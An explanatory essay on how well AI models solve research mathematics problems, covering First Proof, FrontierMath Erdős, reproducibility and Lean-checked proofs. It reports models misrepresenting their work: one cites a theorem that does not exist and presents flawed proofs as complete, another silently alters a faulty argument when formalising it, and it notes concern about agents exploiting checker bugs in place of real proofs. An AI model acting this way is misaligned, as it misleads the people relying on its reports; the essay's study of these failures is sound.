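Goedecke's argument that experts get more out of models concerns a different kind of work. In his conversation about the Jacobian conjecture, Tao had no list of options to choose from and had to decide what would count as a good explanation. Goedecke, a programmer, admits to being unable to get the same result even with unlimited tokens. Goedecke argues that experts can ask specific questions, as Tao did, and that the way they write prompts the model to answer them as colleagues, with shorter and more technical replies. Goedecke reports the same experience in programming, where someone who knows a codebase can ask, "but don't we already do X?"

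Riedl and Weidmann's results seem to contradict this, since people's solo ability had no detectable relationship with the quality of the model's replies. But their participants received complete questions with a fixed set of answers. The person who wrote the questions had already done the work that Goedecke thinks takes expertise, which users have to do themselves when a task is vague.

The proof that Liam Price obtained in April 2026 is harder to reconcile with Goedecke's argument. Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of Paul Erdős's problems without knowing its history, and a single prompt produced a proof.

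The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Erdős gave each set $A$ a score:

$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \ln a}$$

The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman proved in 2022 that the prime numbers have the highest score of any primitive set, about 1.64. Erdős also conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the maximum score falls towards 1. Lichtman had also tried to prove this but got stuck.

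pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* includes what a commenter says is the prompt. It told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of creative proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. It ended with a reminder that the argument might need new ideas. The model thought for 80 minutes. Apart from the problem itself and a label saying that it was about number theory and primitive sets, the prompt contains no mathematics.

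A person can get a research-level proof without knowing the subject, at least when someone else has stated the problem precisely. Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, while the model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply here. An expert could have kept the model from finding the proof by telling it to start with the standard moves.

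Price already had experience with models, however. He and Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025. His success could reflect what he had learned about prompting, or the number of problems he had tried. Nobody can tell how often this approach works without a count of his failures.

### Getting an answer and recognising it

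Price thought that the output "looked like a right solution" and sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman says the original text was quite poor and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version that makes the main idea clearer. They have also found other uses for the method, which Price almost certainly could not have done.

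The Oxford participants had a simpler version of the same difficulty. A relevant condition often came up in the conversation, but they left it out of their answer. Price could pass his result to people able to judge it, which patients at home and scientists using a model outside their own field usually can't do.

Suppose an amateur collects proofs from a model and one in fifty is correct. The amateur forwards 90% of the correct ones, along with 30% of the wrong ones because they look convincing. The share of forwarded proofs that are correct is then

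$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3} \approx 6\%$$

An expert would have to read about 17 proofs to find a good one. If the sender knew enough to let through only 5% of the wrong proofs, about 27% of those sent would be good, and the expert would read fewer than four to find one. Both senders get equally good proofs from the model, but the less knowledgeable one leaves the expert much more checking to do. In mathematics, proof-checking software can do some of this work, but people still had to explain why Price's proof was interesting.

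## How well do models do on research problems when nobody guides them?

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, solved seven of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. It solved only two of 68 well-known unsolved problems. The organisers of these tests chose the problems in advance, gave every system the same rules and reported failures as well as successes.

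In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained about the lack of evidence on how well models do on research problems without guidance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that he listed four shortcomings. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what these cost. They don't publish the prompts and conversations, so readers can't tell how much a mathematician may have steered the model. And it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models seldom attempt the same questions under the same conditions.

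Leaving out failures can make models look much more successful than they are. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions a database of AI attempts at Erdős's problems, in which only 1–2% had succeeded. People following the news at the time would have seen mostly the successes.

### First Proof in February

First Proof is a project in which academic mathematicians collect problems from their colleagues' current research. The contributors have a short proof for each problem but haven't published it or put it online, so a model can't have memorised it. In February 2026 the organisers released ten such problems and gave anyone a week to work on them. They set no rules about human help and didn't grade the answers.

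OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how staff helped an internal model that was still in training. The model solved two problems over the first weekend and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so these successes belong to several versions of the model. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

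Each of these would be reasonable in ordinary research, but a reader can't tell how many of the five problems the model would have solved without them. OpenAI described the process as "not as clean as we would like". It also initially believed that its proof of another problem was probably right, but withdrew that claim after comments from the organisers and others. According to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts far outperformed their public models in this round. Some of that lead must come from better models and some may come from the help, but the February results don't show how much each contributed.

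### One attempt each, graded blind

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received ten problems and had 24 hours to answer them, with no further input and no limit on tokens. It could use only publicly available models.

The contributors tried candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at high effort, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The test was therefore designed to be hard for the models of that spring, and low scores partly reflect this screening.

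ChatGPT 5.5 Pro entered without a scaffold. OpenAI supplied one short prompt, and the organisers used it for all ten problems at the highest effort setting. The prompt requires a rigorous proof, with a proof or careful citation for every intermediate step, and includes the instructions "work very hard" and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". It contains no mathematics and no advice on strategy, unlike OpenAI's later prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture.

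The other three entries were scaffolds from universities. ProofCouncil, from a team led from ETH Zurich, used models from several companies to criticise and improve ChatGPT's answers. The team includes Liam Price, the amateur who got a proof about primitive sets from a single prompt. These systems had no human help during the test, but people had done plenty of work on them beforehand. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the ProofCouncil team tuned its system on about 30 problems that mathematicians had sent in.

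Two or three specialists, from a pool of thirty, graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the top two counted as a pass. An answer with a mathematical gap could get "minor revisions" only if the grader was confident that an expert could fix the gap without anyone needing to check the correction.

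| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

Published accounts of ProofCouncil's score differ. The editors' verdicts add up to six passes, as does Castelvecchi's count. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to reach nine, which implies seven in June.

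The seventh is almost certainly Problem 6. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for it because errors in OpenAI's service outlasted the scaffold's time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it alone, and Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. ProofCouncil actually solved six of the nine problems it answered. Confusingly, seven is also the number of problems that at least one system solved. Timeouts also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its single pass probably understates what it can do.

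UCLA's scaffold and ProofCouncil used the same base model, but only ProofCouncil's extra spending produced extra proofs. UCLA's scaffold cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT didn't. It spent 93% of its money on the five problems ChatGPT had failed, including $951 on one where its proof was still rejected.

### Which problems the models solved

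How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether models could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimated that Problem 6, which concerns a kind of lattice built from a tree, had taken them four or five months of serious effort. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system solved it.

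Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2, by contrast, was close to existing work. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join the ends, you get a Möbius band, and Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that the strip must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the question for surfaces made of triangles that can change shape, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

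Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Two of them even used his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human who submitted this would have been accused of plagiarism. The solution wasn't in any training data, but most of the idea was. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Tao's fourth shortcoming as a spectrum from copying to legitimate new combinations of known techniques. This case is somewhere in the middle, and keeping a problem unpublished rules out only copying.

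Problem 5 is better evidence of original work. The question was whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one such pattern, using a different method that gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs. The run cost $313, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

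ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's prompt ruled out an incomplete answer, which may have contributed to its failures. On Guth's problem, it cited a theorem from one of his papers that matched the statement it had to prove, then deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it presented its proof as complete, but the proof relied on a misquoted result that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to spot. ProofCouncil, by contrast, labelled its answer to Guth's problem incomplete. Nobody ran ChatGPT without the instruction to keep going, so we don't know whether the prompt caused these failures.

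No person took the test behind Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperform AI. Every problem had a human solution because the organisers required one. A fairer comparison would be with a group of mathematicians seeing ten problems from ten fields for the first time. In February, OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialities could conceivably solve many of that batch in a week.

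### What $1,852 bought in October

The organisers repeated the exercise in October with ten new problems and five systems. This time, reviewers scored correctness, exposition and citation separately. Wrong answers lost marks, so a blank could score better than a wrong answer, and Anthropic's entry left some problems blank. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, with one query per problem at maximum effort.

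Astra's correct answers cost about $5 each on average. The extra cost of each additional problem that ProofCouncil solved was

$$\frac{1888 - 36}{9 - 7} = 926$$

dollars. The same calculation for June gives $3,069 for one extra problem, or roughly half that if we credit ProofCouncil with Problem 6.

The $926 figure would change a lot if ProofCouncil had solved one problem more or fewer. It would have been $1,852 with eight problems solved and $617 with all ten. Ten problems are also too few to show which system is better. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%, and nine out of ten with 60% to 98%. Suppose ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did and two more. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, there would still be a one in four chance that ProofCouncil was the one that solved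 both.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the models inside it. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five base models for ProofCouncil, including Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra Pro alone might have solved eight or nine problems. Measuring the scaffold's effect would require running ProofCouncil with Astra in every role, or running each of its models alone.

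The $1,888 could instead pay for 52 runs of Astra on the whole set. If Astra had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have a 93% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 52 attempts. You would then have to find that proof among 51 others, most of them wrong and many of them convincing. Part of the money spent on a scaffold pays for this sorting.

Reviewers also found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions but only four of Astra's. ProofCouncil's writing was still weak, and a third of its answers got a negative average score for exposition.

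The Humanize scaffold, which ran a weaker open-weight model, Kimi K3, achieved much less than ProofCouncil despite costing slightly more, about $2,000. Every answer it submitted contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The rise from five problems to seven is weak evidence that OpenAI's models improved over the four months. The October problems were different, with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and a change of two in ten could easily be chance. The fall in cost from $117 to $36 is less likely to be chance.

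### Sixty-eight open problems

Somebody has already found a short solution to every problem in First Proof. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by Epoch AI, uses problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on his website about Erdős, including only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He had earlier criticised using his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems were obscure and turned out to be easy.

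On FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, so no referee has to judge the argument. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers and start subagents. On the conjectures in OEIS Open, these two aids made no difference to accuracy compared with a simple loop. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, at launch on 1 September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved none, nor had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

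Astra would have scored three without a correction to its costs. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and removed one solution that had cost $405. This can't fully restore the intended test, because the model could see a budget counter that showed about $160 when it had really spent $300, and it may have worked less hurriedly as a result.

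The solution they removed was to the oldest problem on the list, which Erdős traced back to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. The largest of the first $n$ powers of two is $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of $n$ numbers can never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and the best construction before 2026 had a largest number of about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, in a large enough set, the largest number can be below any chosen fraction of $2^n$.

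Raising the limit from $300 to $500 would have raised the score from 3% to 4% and added one of the most interesting results on the list. Some limit is necessary, but anyone who quotes the 3% score should also mention the $300 limit.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different configurations. Astra solved five of the conjectures across all attempts, including the benchmark run.

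| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (different totals) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (nearly two-colourable graphs) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a pattern) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

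A score of two out of 68 against zero could easily be luck, but across these repeats Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. The other models' failures on those two therefore probably reflect a real difference in ability. By contrast, Astra failed problems 548 and 571 in the benchmark run and solved each in only one of three attempts, at a cost above the limit.

In two of the five cases the conjecture was false. The model would have failed in both if the prompt had told it to assume the statement was true, as OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture did.

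Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that with a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt, a solution costs roughly $10,000, which they suggest is modest for an important open problem. That figure is right for someone who wants a solution to any problem on the list, but it would mislead someone with a particular conjecture in mind. On the five problems in the table, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 others, and none succeeded. A mathematician who cares about one of those 56 could well spend $10,000 on repeated attempts without improving their chance of a proof. The extra attempts raised the total bill to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

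By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the collection of proofs by an internal model that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The total is a quarter of the list in two months, but it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost. Once these proofs enter the training data of new models, Epoch can compare those models fairly only on the remaining problems.

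### What an unguided test leaves out

FrontierMath Erdős scores probably understate models' mathematical ability because the benchmark requires proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model with the right idea could easily exhaust its budget before finishing a formal proof that long. First Proof avoids this problem by having people read the proofs, but thirty specialists have to meet again for every new batch.

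Epoch's test also gives no credit for partial results. If a model showed that proving one of the conjectures would also solve a famous unsolved problem, it would score zero, even though mathematicians might regard that as a sufficient answer for now.

More importantly, both tests give the model a precise question that an expert already considers worth answering, so a system could solve all 68 conjectures without being able to find such questions itself. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same point about their own benchmark, quoting the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that the statements of his key lemmas are often much harder to discover than their proofs.

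The scores also don't show how useful a model would be to a mathematician who can reply to it. In June, ProofCouncil worked on a problem about weighted coin flips. Several weights add up to 1, and each is counted with probability $p$. The task was to find the values of $p$ for which the counted total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. ProofCouncil ruled out every $p$ between a third and 1 except a half, and proved the inequality for two families of fractions, one of which seems to be new. It didn't notice that its main tool was a case of a well-known conjecture by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to settle all sufficiently small values of $p$ as well. The people who posed the problem thought this connection was the most important part of their own solution. A specialist who read ProofCouncil's draft could have pointed it out in one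 sentence.

The referees passed that answer anyway, but other repairable work counted as failure. On Problem 10, about algebras of operators, one referee thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct and that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up. The contributors expected a strong graduate student to need two or three weeks to prove the result from scratch. If both estimates are right, the failed attempt might have saved that student a week or more, provided an expert was available to fix it.

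More mathematicians are now working with models in this way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may be a change in what people disclose. To measure how much the models helped, researchers would need a trial similar to those with physicians, in which some mathematicians work on unpublished problems with a model, others work without one, and the model also attempts the problems alone. First Proof already has the problems and referees needed to test the model alone.

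## Can a result obtained with a language model be reproduced?

Other people can often check a result from a language model even when they can't repeat the run that produced it. In mathematics, software can check whether a formal proof is valid without any information about the prompt, the model or the operator. But outsiders can rarely tell how often the model would find the same proof again, because few researchers publish both their prompts and their failed attempts.

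Bubeck and colleagues write in the introduction to their GPT-5 report that results may depend on small details of the prompts and replies, and so can be "challenging to reproduce". Checking a result, getting the model to produce it again and showing that it does so reliably are different tasks. A physicist can check Lupsasca's symmetries of the black hole equation by substituting them into the equation, without using GPT-5. If someone put his questions to GPT-5 Pro again, the model might fail even though the symmetries are correct. Showing that it finds such symmetries reliably would take many runs, preferably on other equations too. Lupsasca published a link to the conversation, so readers can see what he asked, but one success is weak evidence about how often the model fails.

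### Lucky runs and unlucky runs

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 2% of runs. A laboratory that tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

If the laboratory publishes the proof and the prompt, a colleague who runs the prompt once has a 98% chance of failing, even though neither has done anything wrong. The colleague would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and can only know this if the laboratory reports its failures.

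The same thing can happen when nobody tries more than once. If 100 laboratories each make one attempt, there is again an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and any that does can truthfully report that the model found the proof on the first attempt. Bubeck says the gradient descent paper was the first he tried in an experiment of this type. That rules out a long private search for a paper that worked, but other people may have tried similar experiments without reporting them.

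It is just as easy to read too much into failures. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures still allow at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Estimate from 3/n |
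|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how Epoch runs models on a collection of open problems. Each model gets a Python tool, a command line and web search, and has four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. The protocol is unusually clear, but a model that fails all four runs could still have a success rate of about 50% on that problem.

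Showing that a model is reliable takes many runs. For example, a model has to succeed 29 times in a row before we can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 90%.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Sampling makes runs differ by design, as they did when the Wharton researchers asked GPT-4o the same questions 100 times. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but answers can still differ because computers round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. A chip that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because rounding would remove each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up enormous numbers of terms, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the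 server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked. If rounding changed just one token in 10,000, an answer of 20,000 tokens would have an 86% chance of containing at least one change, and the text after that change could also be different.

Servers can also differ in much cruder ways. Epoch AI found that an effort setting had been lost, and calls failed in Kassis's tests. Someone who repeats a run through another provider may therefore be running the model under different conditions.

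A vendor can change the system prompt, the default effort or the model behind a chat window without changing the product's name, so the name doesn't identify the model. APIs often offer dated versions, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that the Wharton team specified, but vendors eventually retire them. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b and run it years later, so open models are better for experiments that others should be able to repeat, although the strongest models are usually closed.

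Web search adds another source of change, because the pages a model finds today may be different next month. It can also spoil a test of discovery by letting the model find the answer online. The improved version of the gradient descent paper was already online when Bubeck ran his test, so he read the model's reasoning to check that it hadn't searched. A newer model's training data may include both the paper and his report, which could spoil a repeat of the test even without search.

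### What a formal proof settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found. The colleague who couldn't repeat the laboratory's 2% run can check the laboratory's proof with the kernel and get the same result every time.

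In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement it is supposed to prove, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can answer most of these, but checking that the formal statement matches its intended meaning takes a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

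A theorem can be stated incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard writes a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, that version is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally imposed conditions that no numbers can meet, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true.

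The amount of human checking therefore depends more on the definitions behind the statement than on the length of the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains expert-checked definitions for much of mathematics. It lacks some that the Hodge conjecture needs, so one proposed statement of that conjecture relies on over 10,000 extra lines of code. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, using a statement that depended on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is evidence that no definition dropped a group from the list, because the theorem would then be false and unprovable. But a definition that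 let in something extra would make the theorem weaker than intended and still provable.

A Lean proof also doesn't vouch for the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{when } x \ge -1$$

The argument factors the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, since at $x=0$ the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without pointing out the change. Lean accepted this proof, so the theorem is true even though the written argument is wrong.

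Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean code doesn't establish the lemma as written. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review.

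### The Riemann hypothesis

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far of a result that anyone can check and hardly anyone can explain. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which gives the tightest possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

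On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude and says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. He decided not to publish a draft in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

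A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. The statement was the easy part to check, because Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, if $\zeta(s)=0$ and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean still assigns it a value. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

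Several different kernels then accepted the export. The volunteers had good reason to use more than one. According to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and people had begun to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this without being asked to, but wrote con-leche in response to the concern. This checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

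The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran one of the many independent checks made within days of the result, working at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. He also published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he met.

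The discovery is much harder to repeat. Alpöge's note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The Lean code doesn't record what Alpöge asked, which ideas he rejected or how often Claude went wrong. So the proof shows that Alpöge and Claude could do this together, but not how another mathematician would have fared with the same model. Anthropic says that Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis before, and had produced a lesser result about the zeta function instead.

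Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year earlier that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis wouldn't count as a proof for him, because the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding. Cutts estimates that reading 17 million lines would take more than 13 working years. Ellenberg's objection is fair with regard to what mathematicians have learned, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain. Readable proofs carry risks too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours Vakil added a note that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

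The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is already closing. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a shorter, rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, and reading it at Cutts's speed would take 16 working days.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers, in 372 groups, with results from an internal frontier model that it had given about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Giving the number of problems attempted was an improvement on OpenAI's August release of ten results, which left it out.

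OpenAI claims full solutions for about 234 (63%) of the 372 problems often described as solved, and solutions of special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model made some progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

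These totals don't show whether the model would solve the same problems again. If it had a 9% chance on every problem, a repeat of the whole exercise would again produce about 370 results, but only about 35 of them would be on problems it solved the first time. If instead it can always solve those 372 problems and never the rest, it would solve all 372 again. Rerunning the model on a random sample of 100 of its successes would quickly distinguish these possibilities, but only OpenAI can do this because nobody else has the model.

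OpenAI published the prompt and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If that prompt was a fixed template with the problem pasted in, ten examples may be nearly as informative as 372, but readers can't confirm from ten prompts that it was. At least one of the most important results, which shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, didn't come from the standard procedure.

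Checking has gone better, though not perfectly. In a November post on Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader could wrongly assume that Lean has verified the main result of any paper that comes with Lean code. Buzzard also reported that OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code.

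### Results that need an experiment

In the GPT-5 report, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz describes giving GPT-5 Pro data on human T cells that his laboratory had treated with 2-DG, a substance that interferes with how cells use sugar. The model proposed a mechanism and predicted that briefly treating CAR-T cells, which are engineered to attack cancer, with 2-DG during manufacture would make them better at killing cancer cells. The laboratory had already found this effect but hadn't published it.

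Because the data are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, but readers have to take the confirmation on trust. If they repeated the conversation and got the same prediction, they would learn about the model but not about the cells. To test the prediction, another laboratory would have to grow the cells, and if its experiment failed, it would have to work out whether the cause was the prediction, the donors or the technique. One correct prediction is also limited evidence of skill, since a guess about whether the dose would help or harm has a fair chance of being right.

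Data analysis is easier to repeat than a laboratory experiment. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes two amateur astronomers who used the model and the coding agent Codex to look for planets in public data from NASA's Kepler and TESS telescopes. A planet that passes in front of its star causes a small dip in the star's light. If the amateurs keep the program that the model wrote, anyone can run it on the same data and find the same dips, even if the model would write a different program when asked again. Saved code is therefore more useful than a saved prompt for reproducing the result. But a pair of stars that eclipse each other can also cause a dip, so professional astronomers still have to follow up each candidate.

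### What researchers disclose

What a record should include depends on how readers will use it. Readers can check a proof from its text, but they need the full conversation, including the messages that produced nothing useful, to judge the operator's contribution. To estimate reliability, they need the number of attempts and the rules for choosing which to report. Tao's list of complaints covers many of these points, and First Proof avoids many of the problems because its organisers run the systems themselves.

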